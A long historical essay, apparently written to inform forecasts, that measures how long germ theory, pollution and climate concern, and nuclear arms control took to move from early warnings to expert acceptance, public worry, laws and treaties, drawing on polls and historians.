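In an Act of 1852, Parliament had already ordered the water companies to move their intakes upstream. Lawmakers did much of what Snow's theory required without believing it. In 1865 John Simon, the government's chief medical officer, still scorned looking for the cause of cholera under a microscope. According to the book review *Michael Worboys, Spreading germs*, Simon insisted that excrement of every kind had to be kept away from people. He was demanding immediate action more than expressing a settled objection to microbes.

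Counting sanitary laws would overstate how early Parliament accepted germ theory. Parliament passed many of these laws because members wanted cleaner towns, before most of them had heard of the theory.

### How Lister succeeded with weaker evidence

Around 1860 the French chemist Louis Pasteur showed that living microbes cause fermentation and that microbes from the air can spoil liquids. Joseph Lister, a surgeon in Glasgow, suspected that microbes also made wounds rot. From August 1865 he treated compound fractures, in which broken bone has torn the skin, with carbolic acid to kill the microbes. He described his first eleven cases in *The Lancet* in 1867. Two of the eleven patients had died, which was an excellent result at the time.

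The amputation figures that made Lister famous came three years later. Before he introduced antisepsis, 16 of 35 patients had died (46%), and afterwards 6 of 40 did (15%). Ulrich Tröhler's *Statistics and the British controversy about the effects of Joseph Lister’s system*, in the James Lind Library, gives several reasons to doubt these figures. Death rates at the infirmary varied widely from year to year. After arm amputations, they had reached 65–75% in the mid-1850s but were only 12% in 1863. Lister left out 1865, a year when the infirmary as a whole did very well, saying the records were imperfect. Hospitals had also become cleaner and patients better fed, so some of the improvement may not have come from carbolic acid.

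Semmelweis had thousands of patients and a second clinic to compare them with, while Lister had 75 patients and only his own past results for comparison. The quality of their data therefore can't explain why Lister was the one who persuaded other doctors. Lister preferred case histories and laboratory work even when colleagues pressed him for statistics, according to research by the historian Thomas Schlich described in McGill University's *No time for statistics*.

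Lister's main advantage was a mechanism. Pasteur's experiments helped him answer objections like Levy's, because a living germ can multiply, so even a tiny quantity is enough. Lister was also less insulting to surgeons, because he focused on germs in the air above the wound rather than on their hands. Believers in bad air found this easier to accept.

Lister was also a persistent teacher. Worboys (2013), in *Joseph Lister and the performance of antiseptic surgery*, counts 36 more cases that Lister described in detail over the following decade, with instructions as specific as the size of the rag. Lister could be flexible about theory, and in 1875 he told surgeons they could believe in a lifeless chemical ferment instead of germs if they liked, because the treatment would be the same.

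The record in Britain fits poorly with Lynøe and colleagues' description of Lister's method as "rapidly accepted". In 1868–69 surgeons from ten London hospitals reported on carbolic acid. Some were enthusiastic, while others had abandoned it. A decade later William Savory, a leading London surgeon, was still complaining that Lister had produced no proper comparison. *The Lancet* repeatedly suggested setting aside one hospital ward as a test, but apparently nobody did.

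Lister's opponents also had a respectable alternative. Lawson Tait, a Birmingham surgeon, relied on strict cleanliness without carbolic acid, and in 1882 he reported three deaths in a hundred operations to remove ovarian tumors. Tait was wrong about germs, but his patients did well, so he had little reason to adopt Lister's routine, which was slow and expensive and irritated the skin.

### Why anesthesia was faster

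On 16 October 1846, a Boston dentist publicly used ether to anesthetize a surgical patient. By early 1847, most of the leading surgeons of Europe had reported operations with it, according to *Anæsthetics*, an early medical account. The surgeon Atul Gawande contrasts this with antisepsis in his 2013 essay "Slow Ideas". He told Marketplace, in *Why some things go viral, and some don’t* (2013), that anesthesia spread around the world within weeks, while surgeons took more than a generation to accept washing their hands. He argues that better technology and incentives aren't enough to change professional norms, and that people often need to learn a tedious new practice face to face.

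Legal Evolution's *Fast versus slow innovations* (2017) attributes ether's faster spread to the fact that surgeons could try it more easily than antisepsis. Trying ether took one bottle and one patient, while antisepsis meant changing almost every step of an operation. Surgeons also saw ether work within minutes, but they couldn't see the infections that antisepsis prevented.

Anesthesia did spread faster than antisepsis, but the usual account exaggerates the difference. America, where surgeons first demonstrated ether, was slower to adopt it than Europe. *Ether Anesthesia, Its History and Semi-Centennial Anniversary* dates the first recorded operation with ether in New York to February 1847 and in Philadelphia to that July. *Discussion on Anæsthesia* records that a medical editor was surprised to learn in 1852 that the Pennsylvania Hospital had never used anesthetics. *Philadelphia County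 Medical Society*, another report of the same debate, quotes a Philadelphia doctor who admitted that he had distrusted them as "a dangerous innovation".

Gawande's comparison of ether and antisepsis also uses two different milestones. He counts the months until prominent surgeons tried ether, but the generation it took the profession to adopt antisepsis as routine. Surgeons at ten London hospitals had tried Lister's method within two years. Ether still spread much faster, reaching general use in years, while antisepsis took decades.

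How easy a practice was to try also doesn't explain what happened in Vienna. Chlorine was cheap, and the death rate fell to 3% within two months. Doctors seem to have resisted Semmelweis less because of the washing itself than because they would have had to accept that their own hands were spreading the disease. The difficulty of the routine does seem to have mattered in Lister's case. A later article, *Lord Lister*, describes London surgeons who followed his instructions carelessly and got bad results. Onlookers who didn't know Lister's real methods then blamed his system.

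Some of the delay may have been sensible. A reply to Gawande in Cognition and Culture's *The spread of medical innovations* cites a review of ten years of *New England Journal of Medicine* articles. Of the articles that tested standard treatments, more contradicted current practice than supported it. Doctors who wait for better evidence will sometimes reject advances like Lister's, but they will also avoid many useless treatments.

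### When did most doctors accept germs?

At a London debate in April 1875, speakers agreed that bacteria were present in contagious diseases but disagreed about whether they caused them. The physiologist Charlton Bastian argued that the diseased body produced the bacteria itself, as *Selections and Abstracts* (1901) recounts. The strongest evidence that bacteria caused disease came from the German doctor Robert Koch, who in 1876 traced the life cycle of the anthrax bacterium and showed that it caused anthrax. He announced the tuberculosis bacterium in 1882 and identified the cholera bacterium in 1883–84.

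Medical opinion moved quickly over those years. Worboys sees a growing consensus after 1880 that most disease germs were bacteria. In October 1882 the Chicago surgeon Roswell Park, in *The Present Status of Antiseptic Surgery*, called germ theory "an incontestably proved fact". Park was an enthusiast, so the more sober January 1884 survey *Retrospect of Medical Progress* is better evidence. It treats Lister's principle as correct, though few surgeons still followed his exact methods, and treats Koch's work on tuberculosis as promising but unsettled.

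A date of 1882–85 for expert acceptance seems reasonable. Osman and colleagues also place it in the 1880s, about 20 years after Pasteur's work. Worboys would resist any single date, since doctors went on arguing about how bacteria cause illness and why most infected people stay well. Some doctors held out much longer. In 1899 the surgeon George Bantock called modern bacteriology *A Gigantic Mistake*, although few doctors agreed with him, according to the journal that reported this. A hospital journal did not describe all opposition to Lister as gone until *Annotations* (1907).

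### Did the opponents have to die first?

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up familiar with it. If that were generally true, forecasters could use the length of a career to estimate how long experts will take to accept a new idea.

The history of germ theory only partly supports Planck's claim that new scientific ideas win as their opponents die. Bastian rejected germ theory until his death in 1915, but Nightingale accepted it in 1884, in her sixties, and Späth changed his mind about Semmelweis in mid-career. Bastian and Tait, two of the most stubborn opponents, were ten and eighteen years younger than Lister. An opponent's death did not always help either. When Klein died in 1856, Carl Braun, another critic of Semmelweis, took over the first clinic.

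New generations did matter in Scotland, because Lister had taught many of the practitioners there himself. Students of the same age in London often learned to distrust his method.

In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), the economists Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin tested a version of Planck's claim on modern biomedicine. They compared the specialties of 452 eminent scientists who died while still active with similar specialties whose eminent scientists lived. After a death, the scientist's collaborators published less in the field. Researchers who had never worked with the scientist who died, many of them newcomers to the specialty, published about 8% more, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited.

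That is good evidence that eminent scientists deter outsiders. It is weaker evidence for Planck's claim, because the study counts papers rather than changes of belief, and the scientists who died weren't necessarily resisting a correct idea. An increase of 8% is also too small to suggest that fields advance only when eminent scientists die. Germ theory won over most doctors within about half a working lifetime of Lister's papers, which means many of them must have changed their minds.

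### Hamburg and the first laws about germs

In August 1892 cholera broke out in Hamburg and killed about 8,600 people in a few months. Hamburg pumped unfiltered water from the river Elbe. Neighboring Altona took its water from the same river, downstream of Hamburg's sewage, but filtered it through sand and lost only a few hundred people. In some places the border ran down the middle of a street, with cholera on the Hamburg side and almost none on the other.

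The epidemic was a public test of Koch's view that cholera bacteria spread through water. Max von Pettenkofer, Germany's best-known hygienist, believed the bacterium was harmless without certain local soil conditions. That October he drank a culture of it to prove his point and had only mild diarrhea. Most people found the evidence from Altona more persuasive. Hamburg opened its own filtration plant in 1893, but a national epidemics bill that the German government proposed that year did not become law until 1900.

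The first laws clearly based on germ theory seem to date from the 1890s. New York City banned spitting in streetcars and public buildings in 1896, because sputum carries the tuberculosis bacterium. In 1898 Denmark required dairies to heat the skim milk they returned to farms, to stop the same disease spreading among cattle. A historian who knows the local bylaws of the 1880s might well find an earlier example. This dating counts only rules that would not make sense to someone who had never heard of bacteria. It excludes older laws against contagion, an idea that long predates germ theory. Governments had quarantined ships for centuries, and in 1866 Parliament ordered the slaughter of cattle with rinderpest, a contagious disease, while experts still disagreed about what a germ was.

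LA Weekly's *The Gospel of Germs* also credits germ science with laws on tenements, factories and food. These are weaker examples, because New York already had a tenement law in 1867, when its reformers were worried about bad air rather than germs.

International rules came at about the same time. Governments had been meeting since 1851 to agree on measures against cholera, but repeatedly failed, partly because they disagreed about how it spread. They signed lasting conventions at Venice in 1892 and Dresden in 1893. Koch's discovery had settled much of the scientific dispute by then, although worries about the cost of quarantine to trade may have mattered just as much.

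The change is hardest to date for the general public. *The Gospel of Germs*, by Nancy Tomes, describes an American "germ panic" that peaked in the early 1900s. Before that, people had fitted germs into their existing fears. In the 1880s and 1890s they worried about "house diseases" from bad plumbing and poor ventilation, according to Women Writing Architecture's summary of the book. Around 1900 their attention moved to coughing, sneezing and shared drinking cups, according to Kirkus Reviews. Most Americans therefore probably became concerned about germs between 1900 and 1910, but without polls this is little better than an educated guess.

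### The lag to each milestone

| Milestone | Approximate date | Years from 1847 | Years from 1867 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert acceptance | 1882–85 | 35–38 | 15–18 |
| International agreement | 1892–93 | 45–46 | 25–26 |
| First binding law | 1896–1900 | 49–53 | 29–33 |
| Majority concern | 1900–10 | 53–63 | 33–43 |
| Salience | No usable record | – | – |

The figures in the last column would be about five years higher if we counted from Pasteur's work in the early 1860s instead of Lister's papers. The dates come from several countries, and the law and treaty rows list countries that acted early, while most took longer.

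The spread of germ theory itself is better dated from 1867 than from 1847, because Semmelweis blamed decaying matter rather than living germs. But 1847 is a fairer start date for measuring how long a sound warning took to be generally believed. Semmelweis's supporters invited the heads of Europe's maternity clinics to check his results, so the idea did reach people who could act on it. Even 1847 may be too late, since Alexander Gordon had suspected birth attendants of spreading childbed fever in Aberdeen in 1795, as had Oliver Wendell Holmes in Boston in 1843.

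## How fast did environmental concern reach the public and the law?

In 1962 Rachel Carson published *Silent Spring*, a best-seller about pesticides, and by the end of 1970 the United States had a strict national air pollution law and an agency to enforce it. The first laws based on germ theory took about four times as long to follow Lister's papers. Many of the same environmental campaigners took up climate change, and by 1989 most Americans were telling pollsters that they worried about it. Yet the federal government did not limit greenhouse gases from cars until 2010, and climate has never come near the top of the public's list of national problems. Forecasters should time pollution and climate change separately, because an average of the two would not describe either case well.

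### Pollution before *Silent Spring*

Carson, a marine biologist, described how DDT and other pesticides spread through soil, water and food chains and killed birds and fish far from the fields. She wrote for ordinary readers and wanted governments to restrict spraying, so 1962 fits the definition of a start date well.

Scientists were warning about DDT by the mid-1940s, according to EPA's *DDT Regulatory History*. Counting from then instead of from Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* would add about 17 years to every lag. Davies (1977), in *The Greening of American Politics*, traces much of the scientists' alarm to nuclear tests in the early 1950s, when fallout showed how far a single pollutant could travel. By the late 1950s, researchers were finding pesticide residues throughout the environment. President Kennedy's science advisers backed much of Carson's case in 1963, which is a reasonable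 date for expert acceptance, though most of the persuading had happened before her book came out.

Davies calls the Oil Pollution Act of 1924 the first major federal statute aimed explicitly at pollution. In 1948 smog killed 20 people in Donora, Pennsylvania, and made several thousand sick. The outcry eventually led to the first federal air pollution law, in 1955, which funded only research and training. If the count starts at Donora, a strict air law took 22 years instead of eight.

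### Five years of polls

In 1965 Gallup showed Americans a list of ten national problems and asked which three the government should focus on soonest. Only 17% picked air and water pollution, which put it ninth, just behind highway safety. When Gallup repeated the question in late April 1970, 53% chose pollution. It came second, three points behind crime, according to Resources for the Future's *Environment an Enduring Concern*.

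The second poll took place just after the first Earth Day, a nationwide demonstration on April 22, so the 53% may include some short-lived enthusiasm. A separate series suggests that most of the rise came earlier. The Opinion Research Corporation asked people how serious pollution was in their own area. Hazel Erskine, who edited a regular review of polls for *Public Opinion Quarterly*, collected the results in 1972:

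| Called it "very" or "somewhat" serious | 1965 | 1968 | 1970 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air pollution | 28% | 55% | 69% |
| Water pollution | 35% | 58% | 74% |

Majorities were therefore worried by 1968, two years before Earth Day. Erskine called the speed of the change "a miracle of public opinion".

It is harder to say when pollution became salient. In *Earth Day Recollections*, Whitaker (1988), a former Nixon aide, says private White House polls found that 1% of the public thought protecting the environment was important in May 1969, and 25% in May 1971. That can't be literally true, because well over half had called pollution serious in 1968. In another of Nixon's 1971 polls, which HuffPost (2013) found in an archive, 63% called restoring the environment "very important". Whitaker's figures make sense if the pollster asked people to name the country's problems without giving them a list to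 choose from. If so, they are the best evidence that pollution became salient within about two years, around 1970.

An observer in 1968 could easily have missed the coming surge in attention to pollution. Davies built a rough yearly index of this attention from newspaper articles, party platforms, state laws and interest groups' policy statements. It rose from 244 in 1963 to 792 in 1967, then fell by more than half to 360 in 1968. Two specialists wrote in 1969 that national interest in the environmental crisis might have peaked, but the index rose to 769 that year and 1,785 in 1970.

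### How Congress acted so quickly

Neither candidate said much about the environment in the 1968 presidential campaign, and Nixon's staff couldn't recall reporters asking him any questions about it. By late 1969, Senator Edmund Muskie was drafting changes to the Clean Air Act, Senator Henry Jackson was steering a general environmental policy bill through Congress, and Senator Gaylord Nelson was planning Earth Day. All three were Democrats, and Muskie looked likely to run against Nixon in 1972. Davies thinks Nixon took up the environment partly to deprive the Democrats of the issue, although he disliked federal regulation. This is close to Kingdon's idea of a policy window, because the proposals were ready before the political opportunity came.

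Twenty million people took part in Earth Day, by the EPA's count, and Congress closed for the day because so many members were giving speeches in their home states. Earth Day's supporters included liberal Democrats, scientists, middle-class women, young radicals and traditional conservationists. In *The Prehistory of Earth Day*, the historian Adam Rome argues that activists in these groups were not a concerted force until that day brought them together.

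| Date | Measure | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| January 1, 1970 | National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) | Federal agencies must report the likely environmental effects of their projects |
| December 2, 1970 | Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) opens | One agency takes over pollution work from several departments |
| December 31, 1970 | Clean Air Act | National air quality standards and steep cuts in car exhaust |
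| June 14, 1972 | DDT order | Ends nearly all US use of DDT from the end of the year |
| October 18, 1972 | Clean Water Act | Permits for discharging waste, and billions of dollars for sewage treatment |

The Senate passed its version of the Clean Air Act 73 to 0. Nixon vetoed the Clean Water Act because of its cost, and Congress overrode him. EPA's *DDT Ban Takes Effect* (1972) explains that the DDT order exempted public health, quarantine and a few minor crops, and that manufacturers could still export the pesticide.

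Whitaker complains that Congress set deadlines nobody could meet, such as a 1977 date for treating city sewage, and exhaust limits that it later had to postpone. He worked for a White House that wanted cheaper rules, but the postponements did happen, so the date of a law is a poor guide to when the air or water became clean.

The eight-year lag also depends on which law is counted. Congress had already extended the Clean Air Act to car exhaust in 1965, and counting that law shortens the lag to three years. The 1970 law is the better choice because it applied enforceable standards to the whole country and to most major sources. The lag for DDT, the main danger described in Carson's book, was ten years.

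### Downs's issue-attention cycle

Even as Congress was still passing these laws, the economist Anthony Downs predicted that the public would lose interest. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, argued that American attention to most domestic problems goes through five stages:

1. Pre-problem: conditions are bad and some experts are alarmed, but the public hasn't noticed. The problem is often worse at this point than later on.
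2. Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm: a dramatic event makes people aware of the problem, and they expect to solve it soon.
3. Realizing the cost: people learn that a solution would be expensive and that many of them benefit from whatever causes the problem. Drivers, for example, cause smog.
4. Gradual decline: some people become discouraged, some avoid a frightening subject and others get bored, while a newer issue attracts attention.
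5. Post-problem: attention stays low, with occasional revivals. Agencies and programs created in the second stage usually survive, and average attention remains higher than it was at the start.

Downs thought the cycle applied to problems that directly hurt only a minority, arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful group, and are no longer exciting to watch. Dirty air affects nearly everyone, so he expected interest in the environment to fade more slowly than interest in most other problems.

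Attention to pollution did decline much as he predicted. By 1973 the costs were becoming clear. Resources for the Future's *Paradise Postponed* compares an official forecast that controlling air pollution would cost $14.2 billion a year with a central estimate that it did $12.3 billion of damage in 1970, in a range from $6.1 billion to $18.5 billion. Industry resisted harder, inflation rose, and the Arab oil embargo that winter made energy more urgent. When Harris pollsters asked people to name the biggest problems themselves, mentions of pollution dropped sharply after 1970 and had largely disappeared by 1977.

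Concern didn't fall when attention did. Harris also asked directly about air pollution, and the share calling it "very serious" rose from 34% in 1973 to 66% in 1976, while the share for water pollution rose from 40% to 67%. In 1977, after years of rising budgets, 47% of Americans still thought the country spent too little on the environment, and only 11% thought it spent too much. Looking at only one type of question would have misled a forecaster into concluding either that environmentalism was dying (from the open question) or that it would dominate the next election (from the direct one).

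For decades, Americans widely supported protecting the environment but seldom ranked it among the most important national problems. In a January 1996 survey, it came fourteenth of fifteen. Yet in Resources for the Future's *Public Opinion on the Environment*, the opinion researchers Everett Ladd and Karlyn Bowman described support for a healthy environment as "settled". They argued that people stop thinking about a settled issue unless they suspect their leaders of neglecting it. Such suspicion briefly made the environment prominent again in the early 1980s, when many Americans distrusted two of President Reagan's environmental appointees.

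The laws lasted too. Congress added statutes on hazardous waste and toxic chemicals in 1976, well after the peak, and strengthened the Clean Air Act in 1990. Peters and Hogwood looked for the same pattern across the federal government in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985), coding 2,071 creations, replacements and closures of government bodies between 1933 and 1982. In the policy areas where they could compare the periods before and after a peak, activity was on average 66% higher afterwards. They couldn't make this comparison for the environment, because two-thirds of its 33 recorded changes came in the 1970s, at the end of their data. Their study supports Downs's general claim that government activity doesn't fall back to its old level, but provides little evidence about pollution.

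Peters and Hogwood also noticed that Downs doesn't say whether governments act before or after the public realizes the cost. This timing may matter more than anything else in the cycle, because an agency can only outlive the public's enthusiasm if the government sets it up before that enthusiasm fades. Congress passed the main air and water laws in 1970–72, before costs and the oil embargo had changed the public's mood.

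### Climate change from Charney to Paris

In 1979 a panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney reviewed the evidence on carbon dioxide for the US National Academy of Sciences. It estimated that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would warm the planet by about 3°C, with a range of 1.5°C to 4.5°C. The report reached officials who could act on it but very few other people.

The public heard about global warming in June 1988, when the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee during a severe drought that he was 99% certain the recent warming was not a natural fluctuation. Guber and Bosso (2012), in *High Hopes and Bitter Disappointment*, write that few Americans had read or heard anything about global warming before that summer. 1988 therefore fits the definition of a start date better than 1979 does. Counting from the 1979 Charney report is still useful because it shows how long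 the warning stayed among specialists.

Governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988 to summarize the science. In 1990 the panel was confident that emissions would warm the planet, and in 1995 it reported that there was already a "discernible human influence" on the climate. Expert acceptance therefore dates to 1990–95, although a few prominent scientists kept objecting for years.

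International agreement came early but was weak. The 1992 UN climate convention required countries to report their emissions and pursue policies to limit them, but it set no binding caps. In the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, rich countries promised to cut emissions to about 5% below 1990 levels by 2008–12. The protocol took effect in 2005 without the United States. Nearly every country joined the Paris Agreement of 2015, which lets each government choose its own target, with no legal duty to meet it. The United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026.

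Countries moved at very different speeds. Finland introduced a small carbon tax in 1990, two years after Hansen's testimony. Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 was the first national law to set long-term, legally binding limits on a country's total emissions. In the United States, Congress would not pass emissions limits for climate, so regulators used the 1970 Clean Air Act, a law from the pollution wave. They issued their first greenhouse gas limits for cars in 2010, after the Supreme Court ruled that the act covered such gases.

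Climate laws multiplied once the first countries had acted. The Grantham Research Institute in London counted about 60 national climate laws and policies worldwide in its database for 1997 and more than 1,200 for 2017, a doubling roughly every four and a half years. The number of new measures fell from over 100 a year around 2009–13 to about 40 in 2016. The totals include government plans as well as acts of parliament, and a minor efficiency rule counts the same as a national cap on emissions. They are therefore good evidence of how widely governments took up the subject, but not of how strict the measures were.

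### Four decades of worry

Gallup has asked Americans since 1989 how much they personally worry about global warming. In that first poll 35% said "a great deal" and another 28% "a fair amount". A majority was thus concerned within a year of Hansen's testimony. The share with the strongest worry has gone up and down ever since:

| Year | Worry "a great deal" |
|---|---|
| 1989 | 35% |
| 2007 | 41% |
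| 2010 | 28% |
| 2011 | 25% |
| 2017 | 45% |
| 2020 | 46% |
| 2023 | 39% |
| 2026 | 44% |

A gain of nine points in 37 years doesn't look much like the steep middle of an S-shaped curve. Knowledge grew far more than worry. In 1992, 22% of Americans said they did not understand global warming at all, and by 2010 only 3% said so. Other beliefs have also shifted slowly. According to Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.*, the share expecting warming to threaten their own way of life during their lifetime was 25% in 1997 and 45% in 2026.

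The decline after 2007 is the clearest case of Downs's cycle in the climate record. In 2007 Al Gore and the IPCC shared the Nobel Peace Prize, ten large companies asked President Bush for a mandatory limit on emissions, and 36 states had climate plans in place or under development. Campaigners then spent nearly $100 million promoting a national cap-and-trade bill, which would have capped emissions and let companies trade permits. By 2011 the bill had failed, which Guber and Bosso blame on the recession, the fight over health care, well-funded opponents and growing partisanship. The House passed the bill by only 219 to 212 and the Senate never voted on it, so Guber and Bosso overstate its support when they write that the campaigners "even had the votes in Congress".

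The bill failed, so the 2007 surge produced no new climate agency or major federal climate law. The BP oil spill of April 2010 didn't get the bill passed, although similar disasters had helped build support for pollution laws forty years earlier.

### How climate divided the parties

In 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against signing any climate treaty that exempted developing countries from emissions limits or would seriously harm the American economy. Democrats and Republicans were equally wary of the costs, and their voters were not yet far apart on the science. In 2001, 72% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans told Gallup that human pollution was the main cause of warming. By 2026 the gap had grown from 20 points to 62, with 90% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans holding that view.

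Worry has stayed fairly flat overall, but the parties have split here too. The average share of Democrats who worry a great deal rose from 49% in 2009–16 to 69% since 2017, while the average among Republicans fell from 15% to 11%. The Republican share reached a new low of 6% in 2026. Gallup interviews different people each year, so some of this change may come from people switching parties rather than changing their minds.

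The sociologists Aaron McCright and Riley Dunlap (2011) analyzed Gallup surveys from 2001 to 2010. Over that decade, the gap between Democrats and Republicans on whether global warming had already begun grew from about 11 percentage points to about 40. They also found that more educated Democrats were more concerned about warming, but among Republicans the relationship between education and concern was weaker or even negative. This suggests that ignorance was not the main obstacle, since education should otherwise have raised concern in both parties.

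One explanation is elite cues, the signals people take from politicians and commentators they trust. Few voters can check a climate model, so they rely on what their own side thinks. In 1997, Jon Krosnick, Allyson Holbrook and Penny Visser surveyed Americans before and after the Clinton administration's publicity campaign for a climate treaty. Overall opinion barely changed, but Democrats and Republicans moved further apart in their views. Robert Brulle and colleagues later combined 74 surveys from 2002 to 2010 and found that statements by party leaders and the state of the economy predicted changes in concern much better than extreme weather did. Leaders also respond to their voters, so neither study proves that influence went only from leaders to voters. The 1997 surveys are more convincing because they recorded a shift in opinion during a specific campaign.

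Companies promoted doubts about climate science that Republican politicians could repeat. Oil producers had been following public opinion on pollution since at least 1967. In a survey for the American Petroleum Institute that year, 75% of respondents wanted pollution controls on new cars even at a higher price, and the institute concluded that the industry had a huge public information job ahead, according to Climate Files' *1967 API Public Opinion Survey on Air and Water Pollution*. In the 1990s the Global Climate Coalition, a lobby of energy, car and manufacturing firms, publicly stressed the uncertainty of climate science, though its own technical advisers told it in a 1995 draft that the basic science of the greenhouse effect was "well established and cannot be denied". A 1998 plan drafted at the Petroleum Institute defined victory partly as average citizens recognizing "uncertainties"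 in climate science. Conservative think tanks repeated this message in books, newspapers and congressional hearings.

Nobody can say precisely how many people this campaign persuaded, but Britain offers a rough comparison. Its main parties both supported the 2008 Act, and only a handful of members of Parliament voted against it. The Act still came 20 years after Hansen's testimony, and the American car limits took only slightly longer. Party division therefore seems to better explain why American climate rules have been so easy to undo than why they came late. Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026) reports that the second Trump administration has quickly reversed older climate policies. It also cites a Pew Research Center survey in which 87% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans wanted the government to do more.

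### Why pollution was faster

Environmental problems differ in what Rogers called observability, or how easily people notice them. Smog and dead fish are hard to ignore, but carbon dioxide is invisible, and its harm arrives slowly and is easy to mistake for ordinary weather. Polls reflect this difference. Ansolabehere and Konisky point out that more than 80% of Americans have worried at least a fair amount about air pollution, water pollution and toxic waste, but usually only about 55% have worried that much about warming.

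Cost probably mattered more. In a White House poll in May 1971, three-quarters of the public accepted small price increases to control pollution, but six in ten opposed large ones. Pollution control could often start with a filter on a chimney or a device on an exhaust pipe, but cutting carbon dioxide meant replacing the fuels that most of the economy ran on. The companies with the most to lose therefore had far more reason to fight, and voters had more reason to listen to them.

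A country that cleans up its own rivers also enjoys the result, whereas one that cuts its emissions shares the benefit with everyone. This makes international agreement harder, though countries still reached the 1987 ozone treaty fairly quickly. Pollution laws also benefited from lucky political timing. In 1970 neither party had a clear advantage on the environment, so Nixon and Muskie competed to look tougher. By the time climate legislation was ready, Republican politicians had more to gain from opposing it.

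Part of the contrast comes from the counting. Carson's book appeared after decades of pollution laws and research, while Charney's panel was writing near the beginning. People who say climate took several decades are also usually thinking of strong national laws, not the first enforceable rule anywhere. Applying the same five milestones to both makes the difference less uniform:

| Milestone | Pollution, years from 1962 | Climate, years from 1979 | Climate, years from 1988 |
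|---|---|---|---|
| Expert acceptance | 1 | 11–16 | 2–7 |
| Majority concern (US) | 6 | 10 | 1 |
| Salience (US) | 8, lost by the mid-1970s | Not reached after 47 | Not reached after 38 |
| First binding law | 8 (US air), 10 (US DDT ban) | 11 (Finland), 29 (Britain), 31 (US) | 2 (Finland), 20 (Britain), 22 (US) |
| International agreement | 10 (ocean dumping, 1972) | 13 (convention), 18 (Kyoto) | 4 (convention), 9 (Kyoto) |

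If the count starts in 1988, climate reached majority concern and a treaty faster than pollution did. It was much slower to reach salience and strong laws. The treaty row uses the year governments adopted each agreement, and Kyoto's limits came into force eight years later. The response to pollution was also slow in places, as governments didn't agree on a global treaty restricting DDT until 2001, 39 years after *Silent Spring*.

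## How did fear of nuclear weapons lead to arms control?

Within days of the atomic bombing of Hiroshima on August 6, 1945, people around the world knew that a single bomb could destroy a city. Yet the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain accepted no binding limit on their own nuclear programs until August 1963, when they agreed to ban most kinds of nuclear tests. With germ theory and climate change, much of the delay came from persuading people that the danger existed. Few people doubted the danger of nuclear weapons, so the 18-year delay mostly reflects how long governments can take to act on a danger they already accept.

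### Warnings before Hiroshima

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard realized in 1933 that a nuclear chain reaction might release enormous amounts of energy. He assigned his patent on the idea to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. After German chemists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, he asked other physicists to stop publishing their results, but a team in Paris published anyway. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports that Katja Grace studied these efforts in 2015 and found that they had limited or ambiguous success at best.

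The most effective early warning about nuclear weapons sped up their development. Szilard feared a German bomb most of all, so in 1939 he helped write the letter in which Albert Einstein urged President Roosevelt to support uranium research. The letter helped start the American bomb program.

In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr asked Roosevelt and Winston Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and start negotiating before an arms race began. Churchill thought Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes". In June 1945 seven scientists in Chicago, led by James Franck, advised the government to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place before using it on a city. The Franck Report warned that the American monopoly would last only a few years and that a surprise attack would make international agreement harder. A scientific panel that included J. Robert Oppenheimer, head of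 the Los Alamos laboratory, replied that it could see no acceptable alternative to direct military use.

Many of the scientists who knew most about the bomb had thus recognized the danger before the public knew the bomb existed. Their warnings had little effect on the decision to use it.

### Why the Baruch Plan failed

After Hiroshima, Americans wanted protection from the bomb but did not want to give it up. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) cites surveys from September 1945 in which about 70% of Americans opposed sharing the secret of the bomb with other countries, although 90% thought the United States could not keep the secret for long. In October, 67% wanted the major powers to agree never to use atomic bombs in war, but only 17% supported control through the UN Security Council.

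In March 1946 a group of consultants led by Oppenheimer wrote a detailed plan for the State Department, known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report after the two officials in charge. They wanted a UN authority to own the world's uranium and run every plant that could help make a bomb, because they didn't think inspections would be enough. The authority would spread these plants across several countries, so that no country gained a decisive advantage if the system collapsed. The United States would hand over its own bombs and factories in stages.

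The consultants also relied on "denaturing", or mixing another isotope into reactor fuel to make it useless for bombs. Critics soon objected, correctly, that this was impractical.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. On June 14, 1946, Baruch told the UN Atomic Energy Commission that it faced "a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). He had changed the plan so that violators would be punished swiftly, with no Security Council veto to protect them, and private companies would keep much of the mining and refining. The first step would now be a survey of Soviet uranium and other resources, before the Americans gave up anything comparable.

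Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed almost the opposite. Countries would destroy all atomic bombs within three months of a treaty, keep the veto and punish violators under their own laws. In December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more causes than it needed. They describe two that better diplomacy could hardly have removed:

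- Any staged plan favors one side first. Under Baruch's, the United States could learn where Soviet uranium was and then walk away with its bombs.
- Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them Soviet military secrets. The side under inspection would have become more vulnerable by proving that it was honest.

Neither the American nor the Soviet government wanted an agreement very much. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb program, usually said the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. Scientists who said a few years were much closer, but officials and the public tended to believe Groves because he had access to the most secret information. Officials who expected a long monopoly saw little reason to trade it away. News of Soviet atomic spies in February 1946 further weakened support for an agreement. Stalin had already committed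 to building a bomb.

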